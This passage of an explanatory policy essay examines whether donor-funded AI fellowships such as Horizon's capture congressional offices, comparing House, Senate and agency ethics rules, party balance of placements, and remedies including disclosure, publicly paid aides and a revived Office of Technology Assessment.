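Capture occurs if a donor's money determines which kinds of expert are available when an office needs one, even if the fellows take no instructions from the donor.

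A lobbyist might get half an hour with a legislative aide, while a fellow works in the office all year, sees drafts before outsiders do, and has the trust of colleagues. A Senate office with no budget for a technologist will naturally choose from the people it can get for free. If most of those people learned about AI through organizations concerned about catastrophe, the office may come to see catastrophe as the main subject of AI policy, even if everyone involved is sincere.

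This matters because Congress may not focus on AI for long. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write a White House blueprint on AI rights, told Politico that people expect to "get one shot" before lawmakers lose interest. Raji worried that this chance would go to speculative dangers instead of bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought that effective altruists were much better organized than their critics. Civil rights and consumer groups had held a briefing on Capitol Hill that September, but a briefing is far shorter than a fellowship.

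The effect can also outlast the fellowship. An office that hires its fellow gets a permanent employee who came through the donor's program, and it may later ask that person to help choose the next fellow. Programs count such a hire as a success, so high retention, if it's real, is evidence both that a fellowship works and that whatever outlook it brings into government will remain there.

Career incentives may strengthen the effect. Many fellows hope to work at think tanks afterward, and Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to CSET and gave heavily to RAND. Even without any threat, a fellow might reasonably wonder how a memo ridiculing catastrophic risk would look in a job interview.

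David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the House's ethics office, worried mainly about disclosure. He asked Politico's readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that seemed independent. The comparison is a little unfair to Horizon, which isn't a lobbying organization and reported no lobbying in its 2022 tax filing. But he recommended full disclosure of where fellows come from, which would be a very small burden on a program. The growth of donor-advised funds among Horizon's backers has made that recommendation more relevant.

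### The defenders' reply

Horizon's main defense is that hosts choose their fellows and decide what they work on, and that a member of Congress can ignore a fellow's advice. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa, and Russian biotechnology research. This range of projects suggests that Horizon isn't trying to make Washington think only about extinction.

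The host's control is a good answer to the claim that Horizon runs Senate offices from a distance. It is a less convincing answer to the critics' best argument, because hosts choose from people Horizon has already selected. Horizon also decides which subjects qualify. Open Philanthropy's original call asked for people interested in "high-priority emerging technologies," particularly AI and biotechnology. Both were among Open Philanthropy's main concerns, although by 2023 many people in Congress would have picked AI too.

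Defenders also point out that fellows disagree with each other. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows were skeptical of export controls or effective altruism, and the Examiner noted that fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. Zwetsloot said that former employees of AI companies were often critical of those companies. These examples rule out a uniform ideology, but they don't show how common the dissenters are. An anonymous survey of fellows and finalists would help, particularly if other congressional technology staff answered the same questions.

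Horizon doesn't take policy positions and says it will refuse donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific outcomes. The rule is sensible, but a donor who agrees with the fellowship's likely results has no reason to ask for anything specific.

The alternatives to fellows aren't neutral either. Travis Moore told Bordelon that when he was a House aide working on a cybersecurity bill, nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a large technology company. Doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable" and eventually led him to found TechCongress. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden called outside fellowships essential for finding experts but said more money for congressional staff would reduce the need for them.

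Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) reported that another group, whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has paid for staff trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London.

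The five companies spent about 16 times as much on lobbying in 2022 as Horizon spent in total in 2023. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their lobbying, though they still spend much less than the technology giants. A dollar spent on a fellow may buy more influence than a dollar spent on a lobbyist, because the fellow works inside the office, but it would have to buy a great deal more for fellowships to be the larger source of outside influence on Congress.

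This is the defenders' best argument. It gives a reason to prefer fellows to lobbyists, but no reason to prefer Horizon fellows to those from a program with more varied donors. It also does little to defend AAAS, since companies that lobby Congress paid for part of its response to the shortage.

### Do fellows change what an office does?

Fellowship programs say their fellows influence policy. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) credits the university's first class of technology ethics and policy fellows with helping to develop a White House executive order on AI. TechCongress makes similar claims about hearings and reports. These claims are awkward for programs that also want to reassure critics, because if fellows are useful because they help write policy, it matters who selects and pays them.

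But an office may have wanted a hearing anyway and used the fellow to prepare better questions. The fellow would then have influenced the quality of the office's work more than its direction, which is what most defenders of these fellowships want. Capture would mean the office adopted a different position or neglected an issue it would otherwise have pursued.

The wider political record gives some reason to doubt that the early fellows captured Congress as a whole. According to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a campaign led by IBM and Meta had persuaded key lawmakers by 2024 to moderate their warnings about AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by the most advanced systems in 2023, was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on them. If Horizon's fellows were trying to frighten Congress into regulating AI, they were losing to the companies,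 though they may still have influenced a few offices or delayed the companies' success.

Researchers could test whether fellows bring capture by using information that Horizon already has. Most of its fellows receive several offers, so some offices make offers that are turned down. Those offices are a natural comparison group for the ones that host fellows. Researchers could count each office's AI bills, letters and hearing questions in the year before and the year after the placement, and have people who don't know which offices hosted fellows sort them by subject. If host offices moved toward catastrophic risk and the others didn't, critics would have much better evidence than a list of where fellows work.

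The fellows' specialties offer another check. A biosecurity fellow like the one in Young's office should have little effect on chip policy. If offices with biosecurity fellows became as interested in chips as those with AI fellows, the cause would probably be something other than the fellows' expertise.

The comparison could exaggerate the effect, because fellows may choose the offices that are about to do the most on AI. Small numbers would be a problem here too. Interviews could help with individual cases such as the GAIN AI Act, if former staff were willing to say who wrote what.

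Former fellows can cause lasting capture only if many of them stay in the offices that matter. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute complained to Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. For most congressional programs, losing people is currently a more obvious problem than lasting capture.

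### The attacks on effective altruism in 2026

Conservative criticism grew sharper in 2026. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* examined Humans First, a group of Trump supporters campaigning for AI regulation. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had early funding from Open Philanthropy. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claimed that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years and hired Republicans "to provide them cover." Humans First's leader, Amy Kremer, replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was.

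The $5.9 billion includes left-of-center political causes and general charitable grants, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy. Horizon's total revenue from 2022 to 2024 was about $29 million, or around 0.5% of that. But the accusation of buying Republican cover could easily extend to fellowships, because Horizon deliberately places people with both parties. Horizon considers this evidence of balance, though the Bull Moose Project might see it as a disguise.

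In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe how Trump administration defense officials joined the attacks on effective altruism in September. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous." Nolan and Forlini interpret the campaign as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation.

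These statements target a movement and its ideas rather than fellowships. They could still affect placements, since an official who might want a Horizon fellow now has to consider how the choice will look to superiors. The Defense Department has hosted Horizon fellows, including one from the 2022 class. Fellows with no ties to effective altruism could lose opportunities because of their program's first donor. Programs with conservative founders, such as the Foundation for American Innovation's seminar, may find it easier to recruit from the administration.

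The first regular test of the attacks' effect will come in April and May 2027, when Horizon's new class talks to possible hosts. A lower placement rate alone wouldn't show that the attacks had worked, because federal agencies have also been cutting staff. But if the Department of War stopped taking fellows while other agencies and Congress took as many as before, the attacks would be the most likely explanation.

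## Ethics rules, party balance and publicly paid alternatives

Agencies such as the Department of War take outside-paid fellows under a federal statute, while the House and Senate make their own rules for congressional offices. The difference matters to the dispute over capture because a fellow's work under the statute is supposed to benefit the organization that sent them, while the House forbids work that benefits that organization.

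### The law for agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets people move temporarily between federal agencies and state governments, universities and some other organizations, but not companies. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is offering advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments, as Horizon seems to do.

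The agency's head must decide that the work concerns and will benefit both organizations. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires a written agreement and reports. A civil servant who goes to a nonprofit under the Act must afterward serve in the government for as long as they were away. The U.S. Code sets no such condition for people assigned to the government, so a fellow can leave as soon as the assignment ends.

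The Act does not appear to let nonprofits pay fellows in Congress, although the Washington Examiner reported that it does. Its definition of a federal agency includes several legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but no House or Senate office or committee. The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the agencies listed. Congressional fellowships depend instead on exceptions that each chamber has made to its own rules.

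### The House exception for education

In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts," which used private money to supplement members' official budgets. The commission behind the ban had concluded that neither corporations nor other private parties should pay for the House's official business. A House ethics committee soon extended the ban to free goods and services, since lending an office a worker is much the same as giving it the worker's salary.

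Fellowships are an exception to that ban. According to the House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a program must primarily benefit the fellow's education rather than the office, and it must not give "undue advantage" to special interests. An organization unaffiliated with any congressional office should run it and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members can choose their own fellows, but neither they nor their staff can raise money for a program that places fellows in their offices.

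AI fellowships fit this exception a little awkwardly. The manual defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career program who still receives their usual pay from an employer, which describes a drug company's scientist on leave better than a recent graduate like Charlie Mlcek. But one of the manual's examples allows an outside program to pay a visiting fellow a stipend, so the committee evidently doesn't insist on this definition.

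The educational test is harder to meet. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it "helps policymakers access deeply needed technical talent," which is a benefit to the office. A year on Capitol Hill is also a good education for a machine learning engineer, so the program can probably pass. Still, the more a program promotes its fellows as essential to Congress, the harder it is to argue that their education is its main purpose.

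Under House ethics rules, an office also shouldn't give a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, a scientist whose pharmaceutical company keeps paying her can work for the Science Committee, but not on legislation that directly benefits the company.

It is much less clear what this means for Horizon, which has no product to sell and earns nothing from a bill on chip exports. The manual's section on fellows doesn't mention a sponsor's donors or explain whether getting a preferred policy adopted counts as a benefit. If only financial benefits count, a Horizon fellow can work on almost anything, which leaves the critics' concern unaddressed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) argues for a broader standard, under which fellows shouldn't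 work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon's first funder was interested in AI policy as a whole, so that standard would keep an AI fellow from working on AI and make the placement pointless.

Enforcement is weak under either reading. Paid fellows must follow the House's code of conduct and its limits on gifts, but the manual says the House technically can't enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ. It recommends that offices have fellows agree to behave creditably, and it warns members that they may be responsible for what a fellow does in their name.

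The violations and complaints that the manual describes involve volunteers and outside advisers, not fellows from established programs. In the closest case, a House investigation in the 1990s found that Representative Newt Gingrich, who had led the push to close Congress's own technology office, had regularly received advice on urban policy from an outside organization's employee. The investigators warned members not to let outside help replace official staff.

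### What the Senate discloses

The Senate has a similar educational test but keeps much better records. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a program mainly benefits the fellow. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because a senator who decides that it does gets a free worker.

Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* is stronger. Anyone who works full time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must be a government employee or agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, which then applies to them as it would to Senate staff. If someone works there for more than four weeks and their pay comes from outside the federal government, their supervisor must report who pays them and how much. The reports are due when the fellow starts, every quarter and when they leave.

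| | Federal agencies | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for outside pay | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Exception for educational programs | Exception for educational programs |
| May the work benefit the sponsor? | Yes, it should benefit both sides | No | Not if it creates even an apparent conflict |
| Record of who pays | Written agreement and reports | Sponsor confirms its role in writing | Quarterly report with payer and amount |
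| Who is responsible | Head of the agency | The member | The senator and the fellow's supervisor |

The best-paid fellows must also disclose their own finances. The Senate's pay threshold for disclosure was $132,552 in 2021 and changes from year to year. Horizon's 2027 base salary of $130,000 would have fallen just below that threshold, and its $190,000 salary for senior fellows would have been well above it. Fellows don't have to file the rapid reports on stock trades that the Senate requires from its well-paid staff. This omission is significant because a fellow might see a draft bill on AI chips before investors do.

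The Senate's reports are useful only if offices file them properly. Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, told a House committee that about 16% of the reports filed between 1988 and 2016 didn't name who paid the fellow. The share was about 14% for reports from April 2016 to July 2018. One office filed 82 reports from 1997 to 2000 and none for the next 11 years, although a sponsor's alumni list shows fellows there in 2009.

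POGO also checked the alumni of a program dating back to 1974 and found no paperwork for 76% of those who had served in the Senate. That figure probably overstates the problem, since the forms POGO reviewed only go back to 1988. The House kept no records of fellows, so POGO had no forms to check there.

Even an accurate form may not show where the money came from. The current form, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), has a space for the sponsoring organization's name and address. A supervisor who enters "Horizon Institute for Public Service" has filled it in correctly, but the entry doesn't identify Dustin Moskovitz or the donor-advised funds as sources of the money. In a simpler case, POGO found a report that named AAAS as the payer when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' association.

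### Counting Republicans and Democrats

Neither chamber of Congress requires a fellowship sponsor to be politically neutral. The Senate's list of fellowships includes the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and American Moment, a conservative group that trains young staff. Horizon and TechCongress, however, present themselves as nonpartisan. The easiest way to check this is to count how many of their fellows work in each party's offices.

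| Program | Republican offices | Democratic offices | Side not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, as counted in November 2025 | 9 | 6 | None reported |
| TechCongress, 2026 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| AAAS's first AI fellows, 2023 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 2 |

The Horizon figures come from the Washington Examiner, the TechCongress figures from its rosters, and the AAAS figures from *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors*, by the law firm Akin. The two fellows in the last column work for committees, which have separate staffs for each party.

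The exact tie is a coincidence, but none of the three programs clearly leans toward one party. If each of Horizon's 15 placements had been equally likely to go to either party, a split at least as uneven as nine to six would occur about 61% of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only at 12 to three, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Rosters this small could therefore fail to show a moderate preference for one party, though not an overwhelming one.

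The placement counts are good evidence against the simplest accusation, that these programs supply staff to only one party. They also show that offices in both parties find the fellows useful enough to supervise. But fellows who work for Republicans aren't necessarily Republicans themselves, and some fellows may take the offer with the most interesting work regardless of party.

Offices also differ in power. In 2026, TechCongress has eight fellows with Democrats and six with Republicans. Its two Republican committee fellows work for the majority, on the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China, while its two Democratic committee fellows work for the minority. The majority largely decides which bills a committee takes up, so the Republican placements may well matter more.

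Party balance is also nearly irrelevant to the critics' best argument about capture, which is that donors shape which experts are available. A program could place people who worry about catastrophic AI risk with 17 Republicans and 17 Democrats. A donor who wanted a law passed would be wise to do so, since most bills need votes from both parties in the Senate. Conversely, a program with an uneven roster might be neutral if one party's offices made more offers.

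Programs could make the counts more informative by publishing how many offices from each party sought a fellow and how many offers each party made. If Republican offices made half the offers but got a fifth of the fellows, that would suggest that the fellows themselves lean Democratic, which a roster alone can't show.

### Four remedies compared

The proposals for reducing outside influence fall into four groups. The table splits the last, staff paid by Congress, into two versions, and its ratings for independence, expertise and speed are rough judgments.

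| Remedy | Cost | Independence | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and recusal | Very low | Exposes dependence on donors without reducing it | Unchanged if recusals are narrow | Months |
| A program for each political camp | About $5 million a year for one of Horizon's size | Each camp depends on its own donors | Limited by the supply of technical people in each camp | One to two years |
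| A wider mix of donors | No public cost, but more fundraising | Better if no donor dominates | Unchanged | Several years |
| An AI aide in every House office | About $35 million a year in salaries | High | Limited by congressional pay | One to two years |
| A central technology office | $6 million to start, perhaps $100 million at full size | High | Potentially the deepest | Several years |

Disclosure is the easiest place to start. Stretton recommended that the House adopt the Senate's reports, that both chambers put them online, and that former fellows wait a year before lobbying the office where they served. When he testified, anyone who wanted to read the Senate forms had to visit an office in Washington. To expose hidden donors, the form could also require the name of anyone who supplied more than, say, 10% of the program's income. A program that received money from an anonymous account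 would then have to identify the donor or turn the money down.

Recusal is harder to design. POGO ran its own congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019, in which fellows agreed not to work on anything that benefited POGO. POGO's staff discussed only employment matters with them, and some fellows had to sell assets or withdraw from particular work. POGO didn't find these restrictions an undue burden. Similar restrictions would be a bigger change for Horizon or TechCongress, because training, career advice and alumni networks are much of what attracts their applicants.

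A workable conflict-of-interest rule for AI fellows would probably restrict work on particular companies rather than on whole subjects. A fellow who came from OpenAI, or whose program had a major donor with a large stake in Anthropic, could work on AI policy in general but not on a bill or investigation aimed mainly at that company. This would address the conflicts that are easiest to prove, but not ideological influence.

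### Separate camps and more donors

Programs that declare their outlook avoid disputes over whether they are neutral. The R Street Institute runs a market-oriented course and the Foundation for American Innovation runs a conservative one, although both train people who already have jobs rather than placing new staff. A Republican office may trust a fellow from a conservative program more than one from Horizon.

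Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that technical talent is scarce overall, "but especially on the right." A conservative placement program might therefore have to accept people with less technical experience or compete with Horizon for the same few candidates. Separate programs aren't necessarily independent of the industry either. The foundation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

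A wider mix of donors would let a program keep its staff and selection process. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors, like its fellows, "span the ideological spectrum." Outsiders can't check whether this is true while so much of the money arrives through donor-advised funds. Adding donors helps only if their priorities differ. Ten foundations worried about catastrophic AI risk would protect a program if one donor suddenly withdrew, but the program would still depend on donors with a common outlook. Adding technology companies would make the donors more varied but worsen conflicts of interest, as AAAS found in 2023.

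### Who pays for Representative Moran's AI fellow

Paying AI staff from Congress's own budget removes the outside sponsor. In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced that he was hiring an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. This appears to be the only case of a House member directly recruiting someone to work solely on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran said that in other offices the person who handles AI also covers several other subjects.

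It isn't certain who will pay the fellow. Moran's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the job a "paid position" in his Washington office, but Horizon fellows are paid too, so the phrase doesn't identify the source of the salary. Irwin describes the fellow as a member of Moran's personal staff but doesn't identify the source either.

The fellow's pay most likely comes from Moran's official budget. House rules would allow an outside program to pay a fellow whom Moran selected, but an unaffiliated organization would have to run the program, and Moran couldn't raise money for it. Moran's office is advertising the job and choosing the fellow, and no sponsor has appeared. Moran also sits on the House Ethics Committee, which interprets these rules, so he should know them.

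If the House does pay, the post is a useful test of whether an ordinary office can hire its own expert. Moran isn't on the committees most relevant to major AI bills, so he can't rely on their specialists. In June, about a month before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, he introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He has also co-sponsored a bill that would require leading companies to be able to shut down their models. One person working only on such bills could help a small office a lot.

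Hiring a similar aide for each of the 435 House offices at the 2025 median salary for a legislative assistant would cost about $35 million a year before benefits. At that pay, many would not be technical experts. Moran's advertisement accepts experience in policy research or national security instead of experience in AI. Higher pay is one way around the problem, and Britain's AI Security Institute has exemptions from the usual civil service pay limits.

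Publicly paid aides wouldn't be neutral either. Politicians can hire people who agree with them, and some of the aides would probably be former Horizon fellows. The difference is that the politicians who chose and paid them would be accountable to voters.

### Rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment

A central office could provide deeper expertise than 435 separate aides. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved its reports. This gave both parties some control over its work, which no private fellowship offers.

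Five House members, including one Republican, introduced a bill in late October 2026 to rebuild Congress's technology expertise office as the Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with Congress's existing research agencies (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Similar bills have failed, and this one will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

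Money is a bigger obstacle than legal authority. The old office was still legally authorized in 2023, according to *Reps. Foster, Takano, Casten, Beyer, and Sen. Luján Lead Effort to Modernize* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2023), but it had no budget. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for $6 million to restart it, after an earlier attempt won a committee's approval but was left out of the final spending law. The new bill specifies no funding.

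OpenAI and Anthropic together spent roughly $6 million on lobbying in 2025, by Transformer's count. That would pay about 46 people at Horizon's standard salary, before benefits and workspace. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a modern equivalent of the old office would need closer to $100 million a year. The idea has support from both sides of politics. Graves and Kevin Kosar argued for it in a 2018 R Street paper, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), written by Max Moran for the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, also argues for it.

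The new office could bring back some of the conflicts it is meant to remove. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. If their employers kept paying them, Congress would again be taking advice from people paid by outside organizations. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act still lists the Office of Technology Assessment as a federal agency, so a university or nonprofit could lend it staff under the existing law if it reopened under its old name. The Act doesn't cover employees of companies. The simplest solution is for Congress to pay all of the office's staff.

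Expanding an existing agency would be quicker than starting a new one. A 2019 study recommended both strengthening Congress's current agencies and creating an advisory office, and Takano (2024) complained that Congress had done only the first. The Government Accountability Office's technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency plans to produce more technology assessments and hire AI specialists faster from 2027 to 2032, though many people have recently left its IT unit.

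How far any of these bodies can replace fellows may depend on how quickly it can answer questions. Germany's parliament kept its own technology assessment office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. That is fast for a careful report but too slow for an aide facing a vote that week. A two-week deadline would be better, but some questions come up in the middle of a negotiation, when only someone in the room can answer. Even if Congress rebuilt its central technology assessment office, it would probably still want technologists in individual offices, and nonprofits will pay for them until Congress does.
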